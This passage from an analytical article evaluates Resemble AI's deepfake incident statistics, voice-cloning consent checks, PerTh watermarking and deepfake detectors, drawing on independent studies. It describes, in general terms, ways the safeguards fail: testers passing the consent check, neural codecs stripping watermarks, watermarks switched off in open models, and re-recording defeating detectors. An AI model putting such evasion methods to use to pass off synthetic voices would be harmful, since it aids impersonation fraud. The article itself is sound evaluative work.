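### The incident count and the "reach" of 407.5 billion

Ahmed also cited Resemble AI's *Deepfake & Agentic AI Incident Database*, which he said had tracked more than 1,500 "verified incidents" in 2026 that cost victims $1.5 billion and had a combined "reach" of about 407.5 billion. SecurityBrief reported that the company compiles the database from media coverage around the world. Members of the public can suggest cases, but only with a link to a published article. "Verified" therefore seems to mean that someone at the company has checked a news report rather than examined the fake itself. The count also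 depends on how much journalists write about deepfakes, so it can rise even if the number of attacks does not.

Resemble AI's published totals for 2025 are inconsistent. Its *Q2 2025 Deepfake Incident Report* (2025) listed 345 incidents for the first quarter and 487 for the second. The next report listed 2,031 for the third, bringing the nine-month total to 2,863. But *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* (2026) listed 1,567 for the whole year, drawn from 3,253 news reports. The third-quarter figure probably included many reports of the same events, although the company had called those incidents "unique". Surfshark, a VPN company that combined Resemble AI's data with another database, counted 580 incidents in the first half of 2025, compared with 832 in the quarterly reports.

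Later counts seem more consistent. Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* reports that the company found 821 attacks and examined 1,760 news reports for the first half of 2026, about the same ratio as in the annual report.

The early reports also used a loose definition of an incident. The list of "major deepfake incidents" for the second quarter of 2025 included a legal brief with citations invented by AI and a copyright suit by Disney and Universal against the image generator Midjourney. The third-quarter list included a picture of a flooded television studio that served as a warning about AI images. Resemble AI rates 64% of the about 2,600 incidents in the current database as low impact. It classes 510, about a fifth of the total, as political disinformation.

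Only 201 incidents in the database have verified losses, which total $2.4 billion. In the 2025 report, a single consumer fraud accounts for $700 million, more than half of that year's $1.28 billion total. The report's figures for consumer fraud ($1.34 billion) and corporate fraud ($74.9 million) add up to more than that total. Resemble AI argues that the true cost is probably far higher because most incident reports give no loss figure. That may well be right, but the database doesn't have enough data to estimate how much higher.

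Ahmed gave no unit for the "reach" of 407.5 billion, which is about 50 times the world's population and so cannot be a number of people. In the database, the company labels reach "potential monthly audience", which suggests that the figure is the sum of the monthly audiences of the outlets that reported each incident. A story on a site with 100 million monthly visitors would then add 100 million, even if only a few thousand people opened it, and the same visitors would count again for the next story.

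The 2025 figures fit this reading. Incidents that only one outlet covered had an average reach of 112 million each. Resemble AI described that year's total, 296.4 billion, as roughly 37 times the global internet population, but that would require about 8 billion internet users, nearly everyone on Earth. If this reading is correct, the total measures the size of the news outlets that covered deepfakes, not how many people saw or believed one.

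## Whether the safeguards work

Ahmed has promoted consent checks, watermarks and deepfake detectors, and Resemble AI has built all three. A consent check comes before anyone clones a voice, a generator adds a watermark as it produces the audio, and a detector examines recordings already in circulation. In its comment to NIST, Resemble AI argued for acting early and called it "insufficient and reactive" to rely only on remedies after fraud or misinformation has occurred.

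### Can a vendor prevent cloning without consent?

Ahmed described the company's consent check to the Senate in 2024. Customers had to record prescribed sentences in the voice they wanted to clone. Speaker verification software then compared this recording with the other audio they had supplied and blocked them if the voices did not match. The prescribed wording makes it harder to reuse an old interview or voicemail, which is unlikely to contain those sentences. Ahmed told the senators that the company's algorithm could "easily" detect misuse.

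Speaker verification can show that both recordings probably come from the same person, but not that this person knew about the clone or agreed to it. The person at risk is often someone other than the customer. Brookman (2025), in *Statement of Justin Brookman*, warned senators that scammers could clone a young relative's voice from social media videos and use it to ask the family for money.

Brookman's employer, the American nonprofit Consumer Reports, had tested six voice-cloning services and published the results in March 2025. Four of them (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) required only a ticked box or similar declaration that the researchers had the right to clone the voice, Claburn reported in The Register. Resemble AI and Descript asked for more. Consumer Reports credited both with making misuse more difficult, according to Biometric Update, and added that "imperfect safeguards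 are better than none".

But the researchers still got past Resemble AI's check, and NBC Miami reported that they did so easily. NBC included Resemble AI among five services with safeguards that were easy to bypass, while Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* says that the other four failed to take basic steps. IT Brew (2025) reported, though, that the clone the researchers obtained from Resemble AI was not a compelling impersonation. A company spokesperson told NBC that Resemble AI had "implemented robust safeguards", but the quoted reply does not address the test.

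The study doesn't show how many would-be impersonators the check stopped, which may be quite a few. But it contradicts Ahmed's assurance that misuse was easy to detect. Resemble AI also charged $1 for a custom clone, and the payment record may deter some people or help investigators later.

Open models are a bigger problem for consent checks. Someone who downloads Chatterbox doesn't go through Resemble AI to clone a voice, so nobody asks for a recording. The company could add a check to the download, but users could delete it. Anyone could also put a copy of the model on a website that doesn't require consent.

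Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, acknowledged to The Register that open software complicates matters, but she still thought it was worth pressing American companies to do better. Ahmed's answer to the senators suggested that many impersonators use whatever is easiest. If so, her view is reasonable, because a consent check can prevent some casual misuse.

### Do watermarks identify fakes?

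PerTh relies on auditory masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter sounds close to it in pitch and time. During a strongly voiced vowel, for example, a listener won't notice a faint tone at a nearby pitch. One neural network adds data to the speech as such faint sounds, and another recovers it. According to Ahmed's testimony, PerTh uses the frequencies most common in speech, so damaging the watermark tends to damage the speech too. Software can read the watermark from any part of a recording except silence.

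Ahmed told the Senate that PerTh's watermark survives MP3 compression. This is difficult because MP3 saves space partly by discarding detail that masking makes inaudible, and PerTh hides its data in that detail. Ahmed also said that the watermark persists through model training. If someone trained a new generator on watermarked speech, the generator's output would carry the mark, and Resemble AI could trace it to the source. Both claims rest on the company's own research.

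Independent tests of other watermarks support the claim about MP3 but not the idea that a watermark is hard to remove. *SoK* (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, 2025) tested nine watermarking methods against 22 kinds of distortion, including noise, re-recording and conversion by AI models. None survived all 22, even though the attacks required no knowledge of how the watermark worked.

Neural codecs are especially damaging to watermarks. They compress speech with a neural network and rebuild it from a very compact summary, which may leave out the watermark. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, tested two leading watermarks, Meta's AudioSeal and Microsoft's WavMark, with the detection threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked clips by mistake. After MP3 compression, the software still found both watermarks in every clip. After three of the neural codecs (Mimi, SNAC and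 NanoCodec), it found them in about 1% of clips or fewer, no better than chance. Speech can pass through a codec simply because someone sends it over a slow connection, so a watermark can be lost even when no one is trying to remove it.

The result depends on the codec, and designers can improve it. AudioSeal survived one neural codec, DAC, in every clip. Juvela also trained a new watermark against two codecs at once. The software then detected it in 77% of clips after NanoCodec, which was not used in the training, but in only 22% after three randomly chosen codecs in a row. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) similarly found that AudioSeal was detectable in every clip after MP3 and in none after the neural codec TiCodec.

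None of these three studies tested PerTh, so it may do better or worse. *VoxWatermark* (Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included it among ten watermarking methods but gave no separate result for it. The study tested software that looks for any watermark without knowing which method produced it. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the better program scored about 63 on unfamiliar watermarks, and 53 or 54 after ordinary distortions. In practice, someone checking a recording needs the right decoder for each watermark it might contain.

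A missing watermark therefore does not show that a recording is real. The generator may never have added one, or may have added one that the checker's software can't read. PerTh's decoder would have found nothing in the Biden robocall if, as Senator Blumenthal said, its maker used ElevenLabs. Compression may have destroyed the watermark, or the user may have switched it off, which is possible even with Resemble AI's open models. Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, switched off the watermark in Chatterbox and DramaBox to produce unmarked speech for an experiment. Müller works for both Resemble AI and the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC.

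Finding a watermark is more informative, but it isn't proof either, because attackers can forge one. Müller and Debus also found that watermarks can mislead deepfake detectors. A detector trained on fakes that carry PerTh and real recordings that don't can learn to treat the watermark as a sign of fakery. When they added PerTh to 100 real English recordings, the false alarm rate of an unnamed vendor's commercial detector rose from 4% to 13%. The vendor confirmed that it had trained the detector on large amounts of speech from Resemble AI's open models.

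Ahmed has proposed that campaigns watermark their genuine speeches, but a detector with this flaw would be more likely to label those speeches fake. When Müller and Debus trained their own detector on marked and unmarked copies of both real and fake speech, the watermark stopped affecting its results. Ahmed's plan would require every detector maker to do the same.

### Can detectors keep up?

Engineers train a deepfake detector on recordings labelled real or fake, and it learns to recognise the small statistical traces that generators leave. DETECT-3B Omni works by recognising such traces. New generators leave different traces, so engineers have to keep updating the training data. Ahmed sees an advantage in having built voice models, because the company can use them to make its own labelled fakes instead of waiting for examples to turn up online. These fakes are cheap to make and correctly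 labelled, but they are most useful against generators similar to the company's own, so it also needs examples from other companies' models.

DETECT-World also checks whether a scene is physically possible. It builds on V-JEPA 2, a Meta model trained on more than a million hours of video to predict missing parts. TB and colleagues give examples of physical errors, such as a shadow that falls the wrong way or a background that moves out of step with the foreground. Checking for these errors doesn't require knowing which generator made the video. In an internal test, DETECT-World caught about 95% of fakes made in the style of Haotian, a face-swapping tool sold to scammers, although it had never been trained on that tool.

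It is unclear what this check does for a voice on its own. Resemble AI's *DETECT-World explained* (2026) opens with a fake phone call from a manager, but a phone call has no lighting or shadows. TB and colleagues describe only one physical check involving sound, which is whether it matches the picture. Resemble AI's *DETECT-World* says that the model judges "every piece of content" both ways, but its examples are also visual. For audio alone, DETECT-World is probably best understood as an improved version of the older method, and the company has published nothing that links its better audio score to physics.

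### Benchmarks and real-world recordings

In 2024 Ahmed told the Senate that Resemble Detect was "up to 98%" accurate. The company now reports audio accuracy of 98.05% for DETECT-3B Omni and 99.47% for DETECT-World. These figures come from a test by Podonos, an outside company that evaluates voice AI. Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* explains that vendors usually choose their own test recordings, so their claims of about 99% can't be compared with one another. Resemble AI made the same criticism in May 2026, when it ranked first of eight systems.

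The test has 4,524 clips of real speech and modern voice clones in six file formats. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, which covers the second round, still ranked Resemble AI first among 16 systems. By November there were 28 systems, and two models from Neural Defend, an Indian company, held the top two places, according to Business Standard's *Neural Defend ranked #1 in the world for audio deepfake detection* (2026), a paid press release that does not give Resemble AI's position. Neural Defend's models each scored 99.93%, which means three mistakes, compared with about 24 for DETECT-World.

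Thirteen systems score above 95%, so the test no longer separates the best detectors very well. It also covers only English. Podonos keeps the answers secret, but the clips are public and new entrants run their own detectors and send in the results, so a vendor could study the clips before submitting. Resemble AI has a business connection to Podonos, having used it to evaluate one of its voice models, but Podonos still ranked a competitor first.

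Another public leaderboard, DFBench, ranked Resemble AI first in 2025 with a lower score of 96.7%. The detector recognised 98.9% of fakes but wrongly flagged 5.6% of real recordings.

Fakes are harder to detect in recordings from outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) collected 56.5 hours of audio from social media and from people who had submitted suspicious files to detection services. Open detectors scored 48% lower on this audio than on earlier benchmarks, by a standard measure of how well they separate real from fake. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. *VoiceWukong* tested 12 detectors on English and Chinese speech and measured their equal error rates. This is the error rate when a detector is set so that the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. The best detector's rate was 13.5%, and all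 the others were above 20%.

These results show that a detector's high score on one set of recordings may not carry over to another, but they mostly concern open detectors and don't show how Resemble AI's product would perform. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) cites detectors that were 99% accurate on a standard test but no better than chance on outside material. TB and colleagues acknowledge that detectors perform much worse in practice against newer generators.

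### The replay study

Some of the most useful evidence on detector failures comes from people at Resemble AI. *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when someone plays a fake through a loudspeaker and records it again. Fraunhofer AISEC led the work, and three of the eight authors had posts at Resemble AI. The team made 132.5 hours of recordings with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone, covering six languages and four text-to-speech models, with equal numbers of real and fake clips.

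Researchers tested six open detectors, and all became less accurate on re-recorded clips. They then retrained the best one on several datasets, and its strongest version had an equal error rate of 4.7% on the original clips and 18.2% on the re-recorded ones. Almost all the extra mistakes were missed fakes. The detector still recognised about 98% of real clips, but its detection rate for fakes from one text-to-speech model fell from 100% to 59%. Adding ordinary noise had little effect, which suggests that re-recording removes the traces the detector relies on.

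Training the detector on speech altered to imitate the rooms and equipment lowered the error rate to 11.0%. Even that may be optimistic, because the researchers took the effects from the same set-ups they used for the test, and a real defender would not know the attacker's room in advance.

The study did not test Resemble AI's own detector. The company says DETECT-3B Omni has protection against replay, but it has not given a figure. Replay also suggests a limit to any physical check for sound, since such a check might look for a room's natural echo and a re-recorded fake has a real one.

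### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 calls are fake and that a detector is right 98% of the time on both real and fake calls. It catches 98 of the fakes, but it also wrongly flags 2% of the 99,900 real calls, or 1,998 calls. Under 5% of its 2,096 alarms are correct.

The table repeats the calculation using published error rates for Resemble AI's detectors. This assumes the detectors would do as well on live calls as in the tests, which is generous.

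| Error rates used | Fakes caught, of 100 | Real calls flagged, of 99,900 | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% right on both kinds | 98 | 1,998 | 4.7% |
| Resemble AI's 2025 entry (DFBench) | 99 | 5,594 | 1.7% |
| DETECT-3B Omni (Podonos) | 99 | 2,498 | 3.8% |
| DETECT-World (TB and colleagues) | 100 | 659 | 13.1% |

DETECT-World's lower false-alarm rate makes a real difference, but about seven in eight of its alarms would still be wrong. A company can set the detector to flag fewer calls, but the detector will then miss more fakes. TB and colleagues advise customers to treat the score as a probability, "not proof of manipulation", and to have people review uncertain cases when the stakes are high.

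The same detector is much more useful on recordings someone already has reason to doubt. If 20 of every 100 voice notes that employees submit for checking are fake, and the detector is right 98% of the time, about 92% of its alarms will be correct. This favours tools like the Copilot plugin over software that listens to every meeting, as long as employees think to use them.
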